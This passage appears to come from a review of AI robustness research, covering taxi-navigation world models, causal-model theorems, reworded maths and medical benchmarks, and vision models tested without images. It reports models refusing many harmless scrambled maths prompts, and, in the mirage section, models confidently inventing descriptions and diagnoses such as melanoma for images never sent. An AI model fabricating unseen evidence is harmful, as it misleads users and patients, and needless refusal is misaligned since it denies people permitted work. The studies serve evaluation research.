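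The random-walk model also trained on more routes than the shortest-path model (91 million compared with 2.9 million) and had about 17 times as many parameters. But the noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model and did no better than the shortest-path model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the noisy-path model also processed more data than the random-walk model, counting repeats (8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion). The random-walk data still included about three times as many distinct routes as the noisy-path data, so quantity may have helped, but the kind of route is the better explanation.

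Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on computer-generated games played almost perfectly no matter which moves the researchers forced on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts' games, like shortest paths, leave out most of the positions that follow a mistake.

Although the random-walk model was more robust, Beckmann and colleagues found that its successful routes between points 10 to 25 moves apart were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest ones. A taxi company that compared the models on ordinary trips would choose the shortest-path model, just as the home test in the two-hospital example favours the model that follows the cue.

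### An accurate map and a lost position

The tests and the drawn maps rely on a model's outputs, and the same output can have different causes. A driver may make wrong turns because her map is wrong, or because she has a good map but has lost track of where she is. Beckmann and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by examining the internal activations of the large random-walk model.

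Averaging the model's activations over rides through each intersection gave a characteristic pattern for that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, comparing these patterns with the activations on new rides identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time.

A pattern can be present without affecting the output, so the researchers also edited it. They took rides where the taxi was one move from its destination and replaced the pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another intersection next to the same destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of trials when the researchers substituted the pattern for a random intersection instead.

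The model also represents the streets. Linear readouts of its activations correctly predicted where a legal move would lead 89% of the time at intersections the researchers had left out of the readouts' training. Another part of the network represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this part, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

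#### How the model loses its place

The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersection patterns into a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Normally the signal for the true intersection is the strongest. That signal weakens when the destination is far away and when the moves so far are unlikely, while interference from other patterns grows as the ride gets longer. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model makes a move that would be legal there but not where the taxi is.

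Many such errors are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them often still makes a legal move. It also uses its record of recent positions to recover its correct location.

This explains why the drawn map looked so strange. The rides used for that map ran between points a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In a similar set of rides, 57% of the illegal moves happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 5.4% of all positions in those rides and 0.1% in training. The comparison with randomly added errors showed that the model's errors were clustered, but that doesn't prove the map was wrong, because a model that loses its place late in long rides also makes clustered errors.

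The detour test leads to the same situations. Beckmann and colleagues ran the harshest version, with a 75% chance of an adversarial detour at each move, on 10,000 trips. The model stopped at its destination on 63.6% of trips, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. Repeated forced moves weakened the position signal because they pushed the taxi away from its destination along improbable routes, but a single one had no noticeable effect. The success rate is somewhat higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues measured, but their estimate has a standard error of five percentage points, and the two studies may have sampled different trips.

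#### Restoring the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the true intersection after every move. On the long trips without detours, the share of rides free of illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures. On the detour test, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating only about a quarter. They describe performance as substantially restored, which is fair for the long trips but generous for the detours. The edit also needs the taxi's true position from outside the model, so it can help diagnose the problem but isn't a repair a taxi company could use.

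Evidence from training also suggests that the weak part is how the model represents its position. The researchers followed a smaller random-walk model through training and measured how well its intersection patterns encoded the full set of legal moves. After 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, the patterns encoded this set correctly for 99% of intersections, but the model completed only 29% of detour rides. By the end of training, it completed 77%. Its encoding of legal moves had barely changed, but it had become much better at representing its exact position. These results come from a single training run.

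The compression test is a poor test of the map itself. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. In every pair, the model represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of errors in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measures how hard the rest of the ride is, as well as whether the model represents its location correctly.

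#### Which models lack a map

These findings overturn the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. They don't rescue the models trained on shortest paths, on which Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements:

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection predicted | Legal moves correctly encoded | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
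| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 63.1% |

The low figures call for caution because they depend on how the researchers read the activations. In a separate experiment, a trained readout found the shortest-path model's current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged patterns. But editing the position with that readout changed the model's next move as intended in only about 20% of trials. The position is present in the activations, but the model seems to make little use of it to choose its moves. Both shortest-path models do represent the direction of the destination. That may be enough on familiar routes, but after an unexpected turn a driver also needs to know the streets.

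### Why robustness requires a causal model

The taxi models suggest that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to cope when those surroundings change. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a similar general result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes one of them, which correlations alone can't do.

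The theorem measures an agent by its regret, the difference between the average score of the best possible policy and the average score of the agent. If the best policy would average 0.90 and the agent averages 0.85, its regret is 0.05. An agent has bounded regret if this difference never exceeds a limit $\delta$ under any shift $\sigma$ in a given set:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

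Here $U$ is the score, $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy under the shift and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy under that shift. The set of shifts includes every change to any variable in the environment that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or moving it by a set amount, and every random mixture of such changes.

By the theorem, anyone who can observe such an agent's choices under all these shifts can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect.

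#### How choices reveal a causal model

Suppose a dispatcher sends taxis over a bridge or through a tunnel without seeing the traffic. The bridge scores 1 if it is clear and −1 if it is jammed, and the tunnel always scores 0. A tester wants to learn $p$, the probability that the bridge is jammed when it rains, by watching only the dispatcher's choices.

The tester announces that it will rain with probability $q$, and that otherwise the police will keep the bridge clear. The bridge's average score is then

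$$q(1 - 2p) + (1 - q) = 1 - 2pq.$$

A perfect dispatcher uses the bridge while this is positive and switches to the tunnel when it reaches zero, at $q = 1/(2p)$. If the tester raises $q$ gradually and sees the dispatcher switch at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.8$. (If rain made jams less likely than not, the tester would mix rain with a forced jam instead.) Repeating the test in dry weather gives the jam rate without rain, and if the two rates differ, rain affects jams.

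The tester can estimate $p$ less precisely if the dispatcher is imperfect. With a regret of up to 0.1, she could switch anywhere between $q = 0.5625$ and $q = 0.6875$, so the tester's estimate of $p$ could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. The full proof applies this method to the variables that directly affect the score, then to their causes, and so on back through the environment.

#### Assumptions and later extensions

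The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since an agent wouldn't need to learn anything if one decision were always best. It also assumes that the tester knows how the score works, and it leaves out a few environments in which a variable's influence cancels out exactly. In the proof, the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that have to work out the shift for themselves.

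The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its score. Diagnosing a patient from an X-ray satisfies this assumption, but navigating a taxi doesn't, because every move changes where the taxi is. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result still holds without this assumption.

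Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many shifts with many goals. Their agent acts in a fixed environment that it can fully observe, and it must achieve sequences of up to $n$ subgoals at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices, one can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

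$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.25 when the sequences have 10 subgoals and about 0.07 when they have 101. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. The paper also proves that when an agent's goals extend only one step ahead, even perfect choices give no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

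#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, and doesn't imply that the agent stores a causal model in a form like the patterns Beckmann and colleagues found. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy. But the random-walk taxi model shows that a network can contain an accurate map and still fail to use it. Deliberately building a world model doesn't solve this either. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan using learned models of their environment, and found that most succeeded far less often after even mild changes to what they saw. A model's accuracy in predicting the environment was also a poor guide to whether plans made with it succeeded.

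The theorem guarantees much less for an agent that faces only a few shifts. The hypothetical hospital model that relies on the genuine sign of disease stays 85% accurate wherever only the irrelevant cue changes, and it doesn't need a causal model for that. It might fail at a hospital where a common treatment clears the sign but leaves the disease. To handle every such change, it would have to represent how the disease, the treatment and the sign affect one another. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned some of these relations, but they don't prove how many.

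An agent without an adequate causal model must exceed the regret limit under at least one of the many shifts the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't identify that shift or give the probability that it will occur in use. If no roads ever closed, the shortest-path taxi model could give excellent directions for years.

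## Language models that depend on familiar wording

The taxi models trained only on efficient routes failed when a ride no longer resembled those routes. Language models may have a similar weakness with text. School mathematics problems are usually short stories with a few numbers, all of them needed, followed by a question. A model can get the right answer by working through the story, by remembering the problem from its training data, or by turning familiar phrases into arithmetic. To find out which, researchers change the wording in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the model still answers correctly.

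### School problems with new names, numbers and clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. It turned each one into a template by replacing names and numbers with variables, and set conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. Filling in each template 50 times produced 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. The study tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples before each problem.

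They also made some problems harder. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10, so the same call costs $18.

GSM-Symbolic tested language models on math problems with added clauses that shouldn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

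| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
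| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to most of these models, but adding the irrelevant clause made all of them perform much worse. Extra length or difficulty can't easily explain this drop, because adding two relevant clauses did less damage.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. They attributed the errors caused by irrelevant clauses to training problems that contain only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number is a shortcut that works on nearly every ordinary test problem. They also noticed that models tended to treat "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context.

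### Chance and larger numbers

The smaller drops in the table may be partly due to chance. For a model that scores 87% on 100 problems, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, so answers shouldn't be treated as weighted coin tosses. They accepted that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply describes an ideal solver, but it doesn't help to decide whether a real model's score has dropped.

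21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the new ones. Chance could produce even a pattern this consistent, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones.

The original problems probably were easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new problems tend to contain larger numbers. They retested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models' results changed significantly, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the significance in half of those cases. For five of the eight, the change also lost significance with all four alternative prompts, two of which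 had the model write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for arithmetic errors and thought them too rare to matter. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But in a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of a correct answer by about two percentage points.

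Changing only the names avoids the arithmetic problem, and average scores then stayed much closer to the originals. But averages can hide changes in individual answers. Gemma2-9b failed to solve some renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts these changes from right to wrong, which it calls flips, in 677 pairs of problems that differ only in names or in number format ("$5" or "5 dollars"). Interpreting the count also requires the number of changes from wrong to right, because a model that is merely inconsistent produces both.

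### Whether the extra clause is really irrelevant

Chance and larger numbers can't explain a fall of 30 or 60 points. A better objection to the irrelevant-clause test is that some of the clauses may be relevant. People usually mention a fact for a reason, so a reader could guess that Oliver's small kiwis aren't supposed to count. Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, which is a defensible reading of an odd question. But o1-preview was simply wrong to take 10% off a shopping bill because prices had been 10% lower the year before, since the question was what the customer should pay now.

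*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this objection. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study across GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which was not statistically significant.

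The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But its tests used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared, and that model's drop in accuracy disappeared too. The choice of clauses therefore explains the different results better than two years of progress does.

The audit may also have been too strict. It rejected a clause saying an item was on sale for €12 last month, although that is no reason to change today's price and the clause is much like the one that misled o1-preview. It kept a clause saying four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to prompt an unnecessary calculation. An audit like this can remove the clauses most likely to mislead a model along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus, the second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the falls in accuracy were still indistinguishable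 from zero. Strictness alone is therefore less likely to explain the result, although the two auditors often disagreed.

Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the errors of the small models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. These should have made clear what the questioner wanted, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Some of the text added to questions in earlier research was also clearly irrelevant. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) includes a question about Jessica's age, which can be worked out from Claire's. After the researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father, prompting methods that had all produced the right answer produced different answers.

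Irrelevant information causes people to make mistakes too, and psychologists have studied the problem. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) cites work by Pasolunghi on how irrelevant information intrudes on the working memory of poor problem solvers, and *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites a study by Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs of word problems with and without irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary as much as the models did, but they reported no pupils' scores. Without human scores on the same altered problems, we can't say whether the models make these mistakes more often than children do.

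### Newer models and harder problems

Sensitivity to wording has nearly vanished in stronger models on school problems, but at least one weaker model still shows it clearly. The effect now appears mainly on harder problems, where it is more difficult to measure.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. Automatic checks confirmed that each rewording left the answer unchanged and that each added sentence was irrelevant. In the table, the scores for altered problems are accuracies weighted toward the most heavily altered text.

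| Model | Unaltered | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the drop in GPT-4o-mini's score, since the other three models handled the same sentences. General ability probably doesn't explain it either, because Phi4-mini was the weakest model on the unaltered problems and its score didn't drop. The conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the task, lowered every model's score, but a model that follows a misleading instruction may still have understood the problem.

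All four models flagged missing essential information at least 92% of the time, but they did worse when the problem had an impossible premise and the arithmetic still worked. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. Phi4-mini flagged it 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged the models from flagging impossible premises, though it didn't stop them from flagging missing information. They seem to detect problems that prevent a calculation more reliably than premises that make no sense.

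*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder mathematics problems, from an American competition called the AIME. The problems were scrambled in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems, and the models were told how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many prompts, which lowered its score but isn't evidence about its mathematical ability. Among open-weight models, the average fall in score was as large as 54%.

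Unfamiliar wording accounts for only part of that fall. The models also had to unscramble the text, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit first. In a separate experiment, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, so lengthy working can cause errors even when the wording is normal.

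*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes gentler changes to olympiad problems, such as rephrasing them, renaming variables and adding irrelevant information. It lists drops in accuracy for leading models, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how common such drops are.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could decide if a set of logical conditions could all be true together. Accuracy changed sharply when researchers reordered the conditions, renamed the variables or added filler, even though the problems stayed the same size. Models were better at answering yes or no than at giving values that met the conditions, so some of their correct answers came without a valid solution.

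### Medical questions without the expected answer

A multiple-choice examination normally includes the correct answer among the options, so a model may only need to recognise it. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions. After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained.

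DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell least, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions. For example, a model that first works out that a patient needs only reassurance should detect that reassurance is no longer an option. The large drops in performance suggest that several models depended on seeing the right answer.

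But the altered questions may also be harder, because the model must reject every specific option, including reasonable second choices. It may also have learned from other examinations that "none of the above" is rarely correct, which would be a test-taking shortcut rather than a gap in medical knowledge. Asking the original questions without options would help separate these explanations. If a model names the right treatment without options but fails the altered question, it has trouble with the format. If it fails both, it was probably relying on the options, which a doctor asking for advice would not supply. Bedi and colleagues did not report such a test, or any doctors' scores on the altered questions.

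### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

A model can also learn to associate a topic with a sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes structure as a sequence of parts of speech, called a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same structure and means nothing, but a model tested in the paper still answered "France".

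To study this dependence on familiar wording under controlled conditions, researchers built training data from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. They used vague phrases, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the wording would not reveal the subject. They then further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 of these examples.

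In the test, they sometimes put a fact into a structure that belonged to another kind of fact, for instance by asking for a place's country in a sentence built like the ones about genre. They also varied the words. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Wording of the prompt | Structure matches the subject | Structure belongs to another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
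| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same types | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the training wording, a mismatch lowered this model's score by 54 points. The two smaller models dropped 51 and 41 points, so size gave no clear protection. Antonyms changed the prompt's meaning but barely affected the score as long as the structure matched.

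The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut, but the training data contained few other cues. The sentences indicated only that two things were associated, so the template was the main sign of whether to answer with a country or a genre. In a mismatched prompt, it is never clear that the answer should be the country, so failing to give it isn't plainly a mistake. Structure alone wasn't enough either, since random words in the right structure scored only 0.13. The Paris example is therefore not typical of these results.

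Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training instructions built from fixed templates. Because they didn't know which templates a model had learned to associate with which task, they treated a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. On a task of judging a text's sentiment, with words in the templates replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

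Part of that gap comes from the method, because a model that failed with one template will often fail with a close rewording of it, whatever caused the first failure. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, since OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data. They also acknowledge that they tested no reasoning models, which did best in the medical study.

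### Telling memory, phrasing and difficulty apart

Rewording a question can't reveal every kind of memorisation. As Shaib and colleagues point out, a model that has memorised the pair "Paris" and "France" will answer correctly however the question is phrased. They suspect that Llama-4-Maverick has memorised answers in this way. It scored 0.84 on familiar templates and 0.81 on unfamiliar ones when judging whether one sentence follows from another. If it had memorised only the exact prompt, even replacing words with synonyms would have made it fail.

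Different comparisons are needed for different explanations:

| Possible basis of the correct answer | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| A memorised answer | The original problem and an equally difficult new one with a different answer |
| Familiar phrasing | The same problem in different words, with the same numbers and answer |
| A rule such as "use every number" | A clause that suggests a calculation and filler of the same length with the same numbers |
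| Ability that runs out on harder problems | An extra relevant step and irrelevant filler of the same length |

New problems are the best check for memorised answers, including on coding benchmarks that models may have seen in training. GSM1K is an unreleased set of new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Golsefid notes that part of the fall in accuracy on retests of this kind has been attributed to memorisation. Changing the numbers in an old problem takes less work than writing a new one, but the new numbers need to be about the same size as the old ones, or the test also measures arithmetic skill.

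*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes the two comparisons that use filler. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, the filler could be a remark that he wears the number five on his shirt. If this remark lowers accuracy as much as the clause about five small kiwis does, the model is reacting to the added text or the stray number. If only the clause about small kiwis lowers accuracy, the model is reacting to the suggestion that they should be subtracted. Someone must still check that the small kiwis are meant to be counted, because otherwise subtracting them would be correct.

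## Vision models that answer questions about images they never received

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Researchers can test whether its answers depend on the image by asking the same question without it. A model that needs the image should reply that it hasn't received one. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that leading models usually describe an image instead.

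A model's description of an image it never received is called a mirage. In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to a real input, such as an extra object in a photograph, whereas in a mirage it invents the whole image. Its answer can still be correct, so a test that checks only answers will mark it as a success.

### Questions with no image attached

Asadi and colleagues measured this with Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. Every question asks about an image, but the researchers sent only the text and didn't mention that the image was missing. On average across the categories, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described an image more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and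 each listed the structures that supposedly proved it. When asked about a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro said it contained exactly 98 people.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps than through their developer interfaces, but adding a line that said one file was attached made them about as common in the apps. This could happen in practice if an upload fails and the surrounding software still reports an attachment.

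The researchers used the same false line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. Part of this bias may come from the prompt, which asked for a "final diagnosis".

The figure of 60% may be somewhat high. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave the same instructions to a smaller judge model and compared its verdicts with human ones. Only about 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages. But the test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and the smaller judge saw only the response, so its task was harder than GPT-5's.

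### Benchmarks without their images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four leading models on six established benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological. They ran each benchmark once with its images and once without, and left the prompt unchanged, so it still told the model to use the image. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

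A model that scores 56% without images and 70% with them has a mirage score of 0.8. Without images, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Microsoft Research, 2025) had already found that leading models often chose the right answer to medical questions after the images were removed.

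The mirage score doesn't account for lucky guesses, so it is 0.8 in the example whether the questions have five options or two. If they have five, guessing gives 20%, so the model is 36 points above chance without images and 50 points above it with them. It keeps 72% of its advantage over guessing when the images are removed. If they are yes-or-no questions, as in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, guessing gives 50%. The model is 6 points above chance without images and 20 points above it with them, so it keeps only 30% of its advantage.

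The results also vary more between models than the averages suggest. Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. But they also report that Gemini 3 Pro, without images, correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. Its accuracy with images was 68.8%, so the images added 37 points and the mirage score is only 0.47. The counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions, conflict with the claim in the same way. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

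### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do on a benchmark from the text alone. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that can't process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers, without the images, from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model scored higher than all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations also resembled those of models that had been given the X-rays.

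Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the original model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. While training on the 100,000 questions, it must have learned patterns that also held in the test. Asadi and colleagues suggest several sources, including how common each disease is, clues in the wording, and habits of the language models that help write benchmark questions. For example, a question about which lung contains fluid implies that there is fluid. If a language model wrote the wrong options and took the right one from a radiologist's report, the right one might also be worded differently. The researchers didn't test which patterns mattered.

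These patterns helped the text-only model much as the hospital's identity helped X-ray classifiers on pooled tests. A doctor's own question comes without answer options, so the model couldn't use any clues those options might contain.

The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA isn't good evidence that a model can read X-rays. The small model doesn't necessarily know more radiology than the radiologists or the leading models, because it had the advantage of studying 100,000 ReXVQA questions. The radiologists hadn't done that and, as far as anyone knows, neither had the leading models.

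### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark developers already knew that some questions can be answered without the image. They usually tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and delete the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this method finds all such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 three benchmarks without images, first with the ordinary prompt and then with an added statement that the image had been removed and the model should guess.

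Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was asked to guess than when it was given the ordinary prompt. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, accuracy was higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 categories, higher with guessing in 5, and equal in 2. Developers who use guesses to filter out questions that don't require the image will therefore keep some that the same model can answer without it. MMMU-Pro's developers had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

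It is unclear why guessing does worse. Asadi and colleagues think that a model that assumes an image is present uses associations that it doesn't use when it guesses, such as patterns in how the benchmark's questions are built. They found that naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmark itself. But the guessing prompt may also have been confusing, since it told GPT-5.1 to answer from the image and then said there wasn't one. The comparison covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is an inference.

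### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a different way of cleaning a benchmark. They first run every model they want to compare without images, using the ordinary prompt. They delete every question that at least one model answers correctly, then run all the models with images on the remaining questions.

With three models, this removed about three-quarters of each benchmark:

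| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, full → cleaned (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full → cleaned (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, full → cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. The swaps are weak evidence, because the new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. But GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to attribute to chance.

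B-Clean also removes many sound questions. If every question in a benchmark had five options and required the image, three models guessing independently would get at least one correct answer on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so B-Clean would delete fewer questions because of lucky guesses. Even so, when it deletes three-quarters of a benchmark, that doesn't mean that three-quarters of the questions were flawed.

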